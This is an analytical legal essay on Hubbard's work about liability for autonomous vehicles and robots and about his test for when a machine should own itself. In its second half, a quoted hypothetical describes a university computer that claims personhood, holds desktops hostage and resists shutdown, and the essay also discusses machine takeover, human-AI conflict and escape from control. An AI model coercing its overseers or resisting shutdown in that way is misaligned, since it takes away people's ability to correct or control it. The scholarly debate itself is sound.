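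Hubbard again says that nobody had shown a need for this. He adds that preemption is unpredictable. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal standard on air bags displaced state tort claims. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it held that a standard giving manufacturers a choice of seat belts did not displace them. Congress could write a clearer rule, but Hubbard expected fierce opposition, partly from people who worry that an industry can capture its regulator. Carmakers are well funded and deal with the regulator constantly, while consumers rely on loose coalitions of poorly funded groups.

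In 2014, federal safety standards covered some individual devices, such as electronic stability control, but not self-driving systems. A broad preemption law passed then would have removed lawsuits over those systems before there was anything to replace them.

### Is reduced liability a subsidy?

Hubbard describes immunity and preemption as "subsidies". The harness, for example, costs $5 million and would prevent $8 million worth of injuries. If buyers don't insist on a harness, an immune manufacturer can save $5 million by leaving it out. The injured people then lose $8 million that they could otherwise have recovered, so in effect they are helping to pay for the car.

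The word "subsidy" is useful because it identifies who pays, which a phrase like "encouraging innovation" can obscure. But whether a new rule counts as a subsidy depends on what we compare it with. Hubbard uses the cost test as his baseline. Someone who used strict liability instead could say that existing law already subsidises manufacturers at victims' expense whenever a precaution would cost more than the injuries it would prevent.

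Not all subsidies are bad, either. A driverless car that crashes less often than human drivers protects pedestrians who never paid for it, so the market may produce too few of these cars. That could justify public support, but supporters of immunity would still have to explain why the support should come from the people the cars injure and not from taxpayers. So I don't think calling immunity a subsidy proves that it is wrong.

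### Critics who think fault no longer works

Later writers have made more careful arguments for change. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that neither products liability nor negligence suits robots whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain, and that strict liability and compulsory no-fault insurance don't solve the problem either. He proposes adding specific duties, such as monitoring robots, building in emergency brakes and supplying software patches. A company would be liable if it failed in these duties and would otherwise face only the ordinary rules.

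This proposal is closer to Hubbard's position than it seems. If regulators adopted its duties as government safety standards, the rules Hubbard describes for such standards would have much the same effect as Rachum-Twaig's proposal.

Ryan Abbott departs further from Hubbard. *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposes that courts judge a machine's act by a negligence standard once the manufacturer shows that the machine is safer than a reasonable person. Abbott presents this as a relaxation of strict liability, but Hubbard says design claims already depend on a cost test, so Abbott's rule might be an improvement for many plaintiffs. The cyclist could argue that a reasonable driver would have braked, which a jury can judge without a robotics expert. Hubbard considers that comparison irrelevant if the car's design is as safe overall as the alternatives. Hubbard's approach makes sense for improving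 a whole fleet, but it makes the cyclist's case much harder to bring.

Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, say that fault makes little sense for a machine, which feels no guilt and responds to penalties only if its code takes them into account. They want the law to concentrate on making companies bear the costs their robots impose. Their point about fault largely fails as an objection to Hubbard, because his test depends on whether a company passed up a precaution that was worth its cost, not on the robot's state of mind. Lemley and Casey themselves keep a cost-based version of negligence for accidents involving human drivers. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that conventional fault analysis can handle complicated robots, and calls a blanket "safe harbor" from liability "fatally flawed".

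Lemley and Casey's more damaging point is that even a perfectly rational company won't account for the harm it causes unless it expects to be held liable. Suppose that $4 million of the $8 million in injuries prevented by the $5 million harness comes from injuries too small to justify a lawsuit. The manufacturer then expects to pay only the other $4 million if it leaves the harness out, so it leaves it out. Hubbard treats uncompensated small claims mainly as a problem for the victims, but they also weaken the incentive that his whole defence of existing law relies on.

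Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose "manufacturer residual liability". Under this rule, a careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if its robot had no defect. Their companion paper, *Liability for robots I* (2021), explains the problem this is meant to fix. A self-driving car may not have the information that one stretch of road is unusually slippery, and ordinary products liability would not treat the missing information as a defect. The victim would get nothing, and the manufacturer would have less reason to build cars that gather information about such places and share it with each other.

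Their model can be reduced to a simple sum. Let r be what the manufacturer spends on research, and let expected accident losses be K/r, so that they fall as research rises. K depends on how much people use the robot, how careful they are and how bad an accident would be. The total cost is:

r + K/r

This is lowest when r equals the square root of K. If we measure r in millions of dollars and set K at 100, an invented figure, we get:

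| Research | Accident losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $20 million | $5 million | $25 million |

In the model, operators and victims take care because they would otherwise bear the loss. The manufacturer therefore bears the total cost and chooses to spend $10 million, which is also the best amount for society.

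A perfectly informed court applying Hubbard's test would reach the same result, finding that a company that spent $5 million on research should have spent $5 million more to prevent $10 million in losses. But in a real court, the plaintiff would have to prove what the extra research would have discovered. Under residual liability, the company has to work this out itself, and it is much better placed to do so. The rule also meets Hubbard's demand for a test of which accidents count, at least in theory.

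However, it applies only to harm from a robot's decisions, so someone would still have to distinguish a bad decision from, say, a brake failure. It also excludes fully autonomous robots, the kind for which Gurney wanted strict liability. And it is a theoretical result. Guerra, Parisi and colleagues (2024) restate it in *Robotic Torts*, but no legislature has tried it on robots.

All these proposals may be too general. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI need different rules, and that treating every AI system as a product, a service, or something that deserves immunity will usually be unworkable. Their argument counts against a single new regime for robots and against assuming that products liability will suit every case.

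### Citations and recent legislation

Some scholars cite Hubbard's article for fairly minor points. In their survey of existing law, Guerra and colleagues cite him only on the lack of systematic federal rules about liability for injuries from civilian drones. Meyer's *Exculpatory Clauses and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which is about contract terms that waive liability, cites his pages on what society gives up by keeping robots so safe. Neither cites his case against special rules. Casey's conclusions resemble Hubbard's, but that doesn't show he got them from Hubbard. None of this is evidence that the article influenced legislation.

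Recent European law gives his argument mixed support. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive entered into force in December 2024 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it can hold manufacturers liable for defects from updates under their control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then markets it also counts as a manufacturer, which addresses part of Calo's worry without granting any immunity. As Hubbard would have wanted, the EU extended ordinary products liability to new technology instead of writing a separate code for robots. The directive also judges a product partly by the safety people are entitled to expect, which is close to the test he defended in 1978.

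The directive differs from Hubbard's position on proof. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, and the injured person shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume that element unless the company proves otherwise. Hubbard, writing about the United States, doubted that legislatures would shift the burden of proof to manufacturers. The directive stops short of a full reversal, but it shows that there are options between leaving the burden on the injured person and abandoning it.

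The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would also have made negligence claims easier to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year.

Two US Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from many suits when professionals such as doctors use their products, as long as the developers publish certain technical information. Congress had passed neither by the end of 2025. Hubbard's question about who compensates the victim applies to the RISE Act. A patient could still sue a doctor who relied on the software carelessly,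 but if the doctor was careful and the software was defective, the patient might get nothing.

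## Hubbard's test for when a machine should own itself

Hubbard begins his 2011 article with a message that appears on every screen at a university. The university's computer system announces that it is now a person and refuses to be a slave. It offers 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep, and until the university agrees, desktop computers will work only when disconnected from the internet. The message is not a prank, and the system seems to have merged with others in government and business, so trying to shut it down would be expensive and useless.

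Hubbard finds two claims in this message. The first is that the system has the capacities that make a human being a person, and the second is that it therefore has a right to own itself. He treats the first as a question of fact, which people can answer by watching what the system does, and whether to grant the right as a matter of law and politics. He points out that adult women plainly have the capacities of persons, yet many cultures still deny them some of the rights.

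### The argument from equality

Hubbard's case for the right has three steps:

1. In liberal political theory, every human being has a right to self-ownership.
2. Liberals justify this right, and their refusal to give it to animals, by pointing to human capacities such as complex reasoning and a sense of self.
3. An artifact with the same capacities should therefore have the same right, unless there is a very good independent reason to refuse.

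Hubbard bases the first two steps on three philosophers. John Locke held in 1690 that each of us has "a property in his own person", and he defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times. Locke said humans are equal because they belong to one species, but he explained this by the faculties they share. John Rawls described a person's life as one lived according to a plan. Ronald Dworkin compared living to making a painting or a poem, and thought each of us is responsible for the result.

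Hubbard argues for a prima facie right, one that holds unless someone shows a good enough reason against it. He requires at least the abilities of an ordinary adult, so the argument does not cover animals as they are now. It would cover an enhanced chimpanzee or a heavily altered human who met the standard.

The second step is the weakest. Some adults will never develop beyond the level of a very young child, and the law still treats them as persons, so their rights can't depend on capacities they lack. Hubbard considers two explanations, that every human life is sacred and that treating disabled people like animals would distress everyone else. He notes that critics can call both speciesist, because they favour our species without a neutral reason. But an opponent might accept that label. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, admitted that he did not know how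 to answer someone whose deepest reason for protecting people is simply that they are human. Hubbard calls such a position dogmatic, but that hardly answers it. His argument still works against anyone who relies on capacities to explain why we may own a chimpanzee.

### What the machine would have to do

The first part of the test, which covers intellect, requires the artifact to take in information from its surroundings, learn from it, and communicate in a way complex enough to show complex thought. The artifact needs no particular senses and perhaps no body. As of 2011, no machine had reliably fooled experienced judges in a typed conversation, the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Today's language models do most of what Hubbard requires, though it is debatable how much they keep learning after their training.

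The second part of the test requires the artifact to have a sense of being one individual over time, to have a plan for its life, and to care whether the plan succeeds. A thermostat has a goal but does not care about reaching it. Hubbard thinks caring requires at least a wish to survive and a sense of some purpose beyond survival. The purpose can be very modest. Rawls imagined a man whose great pleasure is counting blades of grass, and Hubbard would accept a machine that took the same pleasure in it. He does not require the artifact to feel rage, jealousy, deep sorrow or pain as humans do, since some people lack a full range of emotions and are still persons.

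The third part of the test is about living with others, and Hubbard uses Rawls's account of three kinds of community. Members of the closest kind share a whole outlook on religion, morals and politics. Citizens of a modern democracy disagree about much of that but accept fair terms of cooperation. Under a modus vivendi, each side keeps to the arrangement only because it benefits from it. Hubbard requires only a modus vivendi. The artifact must understand what humans want from the bargain and respect their rights in return for its own, but it doesn't have to feel anything for them.

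Hubbard gives three reasons for setting this requirement so low. First, people would probably refuse to believe that a machine had a sense of justice, however strong the evidence. Second, human political communities can function on self-interest, as nations often do with each other. Third, a machine may need to live as a person before it can develop a sense of fairness, much as children do, so demanding fairness first could make it impossible to acquire.

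The first of these reasons is weak because people who would reject any evidence of a machine's sense of justice would presumably also reject evidence that it cares about its life, which Hubbard still requires. The other two are better. We don't take personhood away from people who obey the law only to stay out of prison, and it would be odd to hold machines to a higher standard. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected that frightened egoists could never produce a culture. Hubbard agrees that humans need richer ties than fear and self-interest, but thinks a legal community can exist without them.

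### Can behaviour show that a machine cares?

The obvious objection is that a machine might only simulate all this. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols. The man could give sensible answers to written questions without understanding them, and Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position.

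Hubbard replies that we never observe other people's minds either. We infer their feelings from what they do, and it seems arbitrary not to do the same for machines. The inference fails with a psychopath who shows no empathy or conscience, but we still regard him as a person, even though we may lock him up. Hubbard also compares thinking to flight. An aeroplane flies, though not as a bird does, and a machine might likewise think in its own way. His last example, taken from the philosopher Oswald Hanfling, is a robot called Edward who has passed for human for years and one day reveals what he is. Hubbard doubts that we would then be justified in deciding that Edward had never been a person.

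These replies suit the first part of the test better than the second. We can observe flight and, more or less, problem solving, but whether we can observe caring in the same way is in dispute. Hubbard acknowledges in a footnote that the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who also uses the comparison with flight, allowed that it might fail for emotion. In the third part, Hubbard says that simulated empathy is good enough because humans only need the machine to respond properly. But in the second part he distinguishes a machine that cares from a complicated thermostat, so he needs a difference between real and apparent caring that his reply to Searle treats as unimportant.

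A language model can fluently describe its hopes for the next ten years, and describe different hopes when its instructions change. Such answers are weak evidence that anything matters to the model, because it learned from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people constantly talk about their plans and fears. Solum had already remarked in 1992 that it would be easy to write a program that demanded its freedom under the Thirteenth Amendment.

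Hubbard could fairly say that he never meant to rely on statements alone, since he asks for an entity that makes a plan and carries it out over a substantial time. So we might look for a system that returns to the same project without prompting, across many settings, and gives up other rewards for it. This behavior would be better evidence than statements, but a company can also train or instruct software to pursue a goal stubbornly, and that software's persistence would be no better evidence than a thermostat's.

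Solum's position deals with this better. He thought behaviour could be very good evidence of consciousness or feeling, but that knowledge of how the machine works could rebut it. If scientists came to understand consciousness, and somebody then built a program that produced only its outward signs, we would have good reason not to treat that program as conscious. This argument also weakens Hubbard's charge of speciesism. We trust other people's behaviour partly because they are built as we are. When we know that a company trained a system to produce humanlike text, we have another explanation for that text. Considering it isn't prejudice, though it doesn't prove that the system feels nothing.

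Hubbard sees a risk that people will judge machines too strictly or too generously. They may protect their special status by demanding proof that no human could supply, but they also treat robot dogs like real dogs and apply gender stereotypes to computer voices. Hubbard leaves the details of administering the test to others, so the article doesn't say who would judge a machine or how sure they would have to be.

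### Owners, debts and the balance of power

Suppose a machine passes. Hubbard's prima facie right still leaves room for reasons to refuse, and he takes two of them seriously.

The first is the owner's investment. Locke thought people own what they make, which seems to give a company a claim to its machine. But parents make children without owning them, and Solum adds that if scientists built an exact copy of a human being from raw materials, nobody would think that person a slave. He concludes that the maker's claim has no bearing on whether the machine is a person. Hubbard is more sympathetic to investors, because a company that spends millions on a computer expects a return, whereas parents know they are raising a person. He suggests that the machine could repay the cost of producing it, as free machines do in Iain M. Banks's novel *Consider Phlebas*. The machine would be a person with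 a debt, and the company would bear whatever the machine could not afford to repay.

Having a machine repay its cost to the company that built it is fairer than ownership, but it would make the machine a poor investment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine costs $1 billion and is equally likely to be able to repay all of it or only $600 million. The company would get back $800 million on average and could never make a profit. It would do better to build machines that fail the test, or to make sure nobody applies it. Letting the company charge interest would help, but the machine would then take longer to repay its debt.

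The second reason is that machines might replace humans as the dominant species. Hubbard finds this more respectable than the wish to keep useful slaves. He still thinks denying personhood would be a bad response to that risk, because somebody would have to keep very capable beings in subjection. Exterminating them instead would in effect be genocide.

He sets these against the argument from equality and several practical reasons to grant the right. A country with autonomous computers might outcompete one without them. Machines that never wanted to dominate us might start to want to in order to resist our domination. An arrangement that gives rights to both humans and machines is more stable than one that gives them only to humans.

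Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein develop the point about stability in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other. These figures are invented, and show what one side gets:

| | Other side keeps the peace | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the peace** | 5 | 0 |
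| **Attack** | 6 | 2 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If peace allows trade worth another 3 to each side, mutual peace is worth 8 to each, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for torts. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would, on its own, do little for human safety.

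That is a modus vivendi in Hubbard's sense, and Rawls saw that such arrangements last only while the interests of both sides happen to coincide. If the machines grew strong enough that a successful attack was worth 10 to them, the trade would no longer deter them from attacking. The prudential case for personhood is therefore weakest if machines become much more powerful than we are, which is when people would most want it to work. Hubbard hopes that a bargain might by then have grown into a community with shared values, but he offers this only as a possibility.

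### Stopping earlier, and the evidence of fiction

Solum thought that if AI systems really threatened humans, we should not create them. In Part V of his article, Hubbard asks whether we could hold back. He doubts that refusing to create them would be speciesist, since it is hard to show that we owe anything to beings who don't yet exist. But he worries that a ban would be hard to enforce, because the technology improves in small, useful steps and no single step is obviously the one to forbid. He compares the problem to human cloning. Most people opposed it, yet Congress failed to pass a law on reproductive cloning, and the United Nations gave up on a worldwide treaty. Hubbard also knew of no way to program a machine so that it could never become self-conscious or escape control.

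Hubbard is unconvinced by the reasons others have given for not worrying about machines taking over. Some said that machines wouldn't want to, which assumes that they stay primitive. Some said that humans would win a war against them, which he calls "rather cold comfort". Others expected people and machines to merge, but that would leave anyone who hadn't merged in a precarious position.

Hubbard then turns to science fiction, because there were no real cases to study. He sorts the stories by whether humans and machines end up at war, as masters and slaves, in a modus vivendi, in a shared society, or living mostly apart. His longest discussion is of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them, and preserve itself, in that order. Hubbard calls these laws a slave code and shows that they fail even in Asimov's books. Someone redefines "human" to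 mean only the people of one planet, so the robots can kill everyone else. Two robots work out a higher law about the good of humanity, and one of them uses it to let the Earth become uninhabitable.

In Rudy Rucker's novels, by contrast, free robots live on the Moon and sell replacement organs to humans who dislike the robots. Hubbard finds fewer stories of real equality. The best known is the *Star Trek* episode in which the android Data wins his freedom at a trial. But humans give up little by accepting him, because there are few self-conscious androids in that world and Data is very polite.

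The stories Hubbard cites are useful for testing rules, and the Asimov examples show how a simple command can go wrong. But Hubbard also relies on the stories when he says that most of them portray self-conscious beings as wanting autonomy. Human authors wrote all of them, for readers who like characters with desires. He warns that storytelling can distort the analysis, but he doesn't apply the warning here. A machine could conceivably be self-conscious and not mind having an owner.

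### Votes and copies

Hubbard limits his conclusion to self-ownership. He does not decide whether machine persons could vote, hold office, marry humans or accumulate wealth for centuries. The hardest problem is copying. If a machine can duplicate itself, he asks whether each duplicate would get a vote, own any of the original's property or go to prison for the original's crimes. He suggests identifying a machine person by its memory, behaviour and stable sense of self, and borrowing from the rules that let courts look behind a corporation to find who is really responsible.

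The question of voting can reasonably wait, but copies affect the test itself. A company can run one language model in thousands of separate conversations at once. Anyone applying the test must decide whether the candidate is the model, one conversation, or all of them together before asking whether it has a life plan. If each copy counts, a machine that passes can quickly create many new self-owners.

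### Other views of machine personhood

Hubbard says in his abstract that the question had never received detailed jurisprudential analysis. This is a little unfair to Solum, whom he cites in two footnotes. Solum had spent much of his essay on an AI that sues for its freedom, and had answered many of the same objections. Hubbard added a positive test, supported by a theory of community.

James Boyle (2011) was working on a similar problem at the same time. In *Endowed by Their Creator?*, an essay dated 9 March 2011, he asked how constitutional law would classify created beings that have some human attributes and lack others. Hubbard does not mention the essay in his article. Daniel Osborne later argued, much as Hubbard had, that the law should develop a test for humanlike AI before it needs one.

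Gervais (2023), in *Not Quite Like Us?*, takes the opposite side. He wants a distinction between humans and machines that a court could apply, and he finds it in how humans think. He believes machines may imitate human thinking but will probably never think that way themselves. Hubbard would call this a refusal to judge by function. But Gervais's position is easier to defend for a language model than it would have been for the university's computer, because we know that language models learn in large part by imitation.

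Joel Leibo and colleagues avoid the argument about minds in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as needed. A society might let an AI system make contracts, so that there is somebody to penalise for breaking them, without deciding whether the system is conscious. Hubbard also declines to settle what consciousness is, but he can't separate rights as freely, because he thinks a being's other rights mean little if its owner can override them. The pragmatic approach suits present systems better, but it gives less protection to a machine that cared about its life, because a society could withdraw the rights once they stopped being useful.

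### Statutes and the Pope's objection

American law is moving away from Hubbard's proposal. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, and North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. These laws make no exception for a machine with human capacities, so a machine that passed Hubbard's test would still not be a legal person under them. A later legislature could repeal them. They also could not defeat a claim under the federal Constitution like the one Solum imagined if a court accepted it, though no court has.

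Pope Leo XIV raised a different objection on 30 October 2026, when he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). This objection doesn't depend on what machines can feel, so passing a test of capacity would not answer it.

Hubbard has a partial reply, because he insists that persons answer for what they do and would make a self-owning robot liable for its own torts. But a victim could collect damages only if the robot had money or insurance. Under his repayment scheme, a newly freed machine would owe money to the company that built it, and the victim might have to compete with that company for the machine's earnings. Unless the builder also remained liable for defects in the machine's design, personhood could leave the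 victim worse off than under the ordinary product law Hubbard defends elsewhere.
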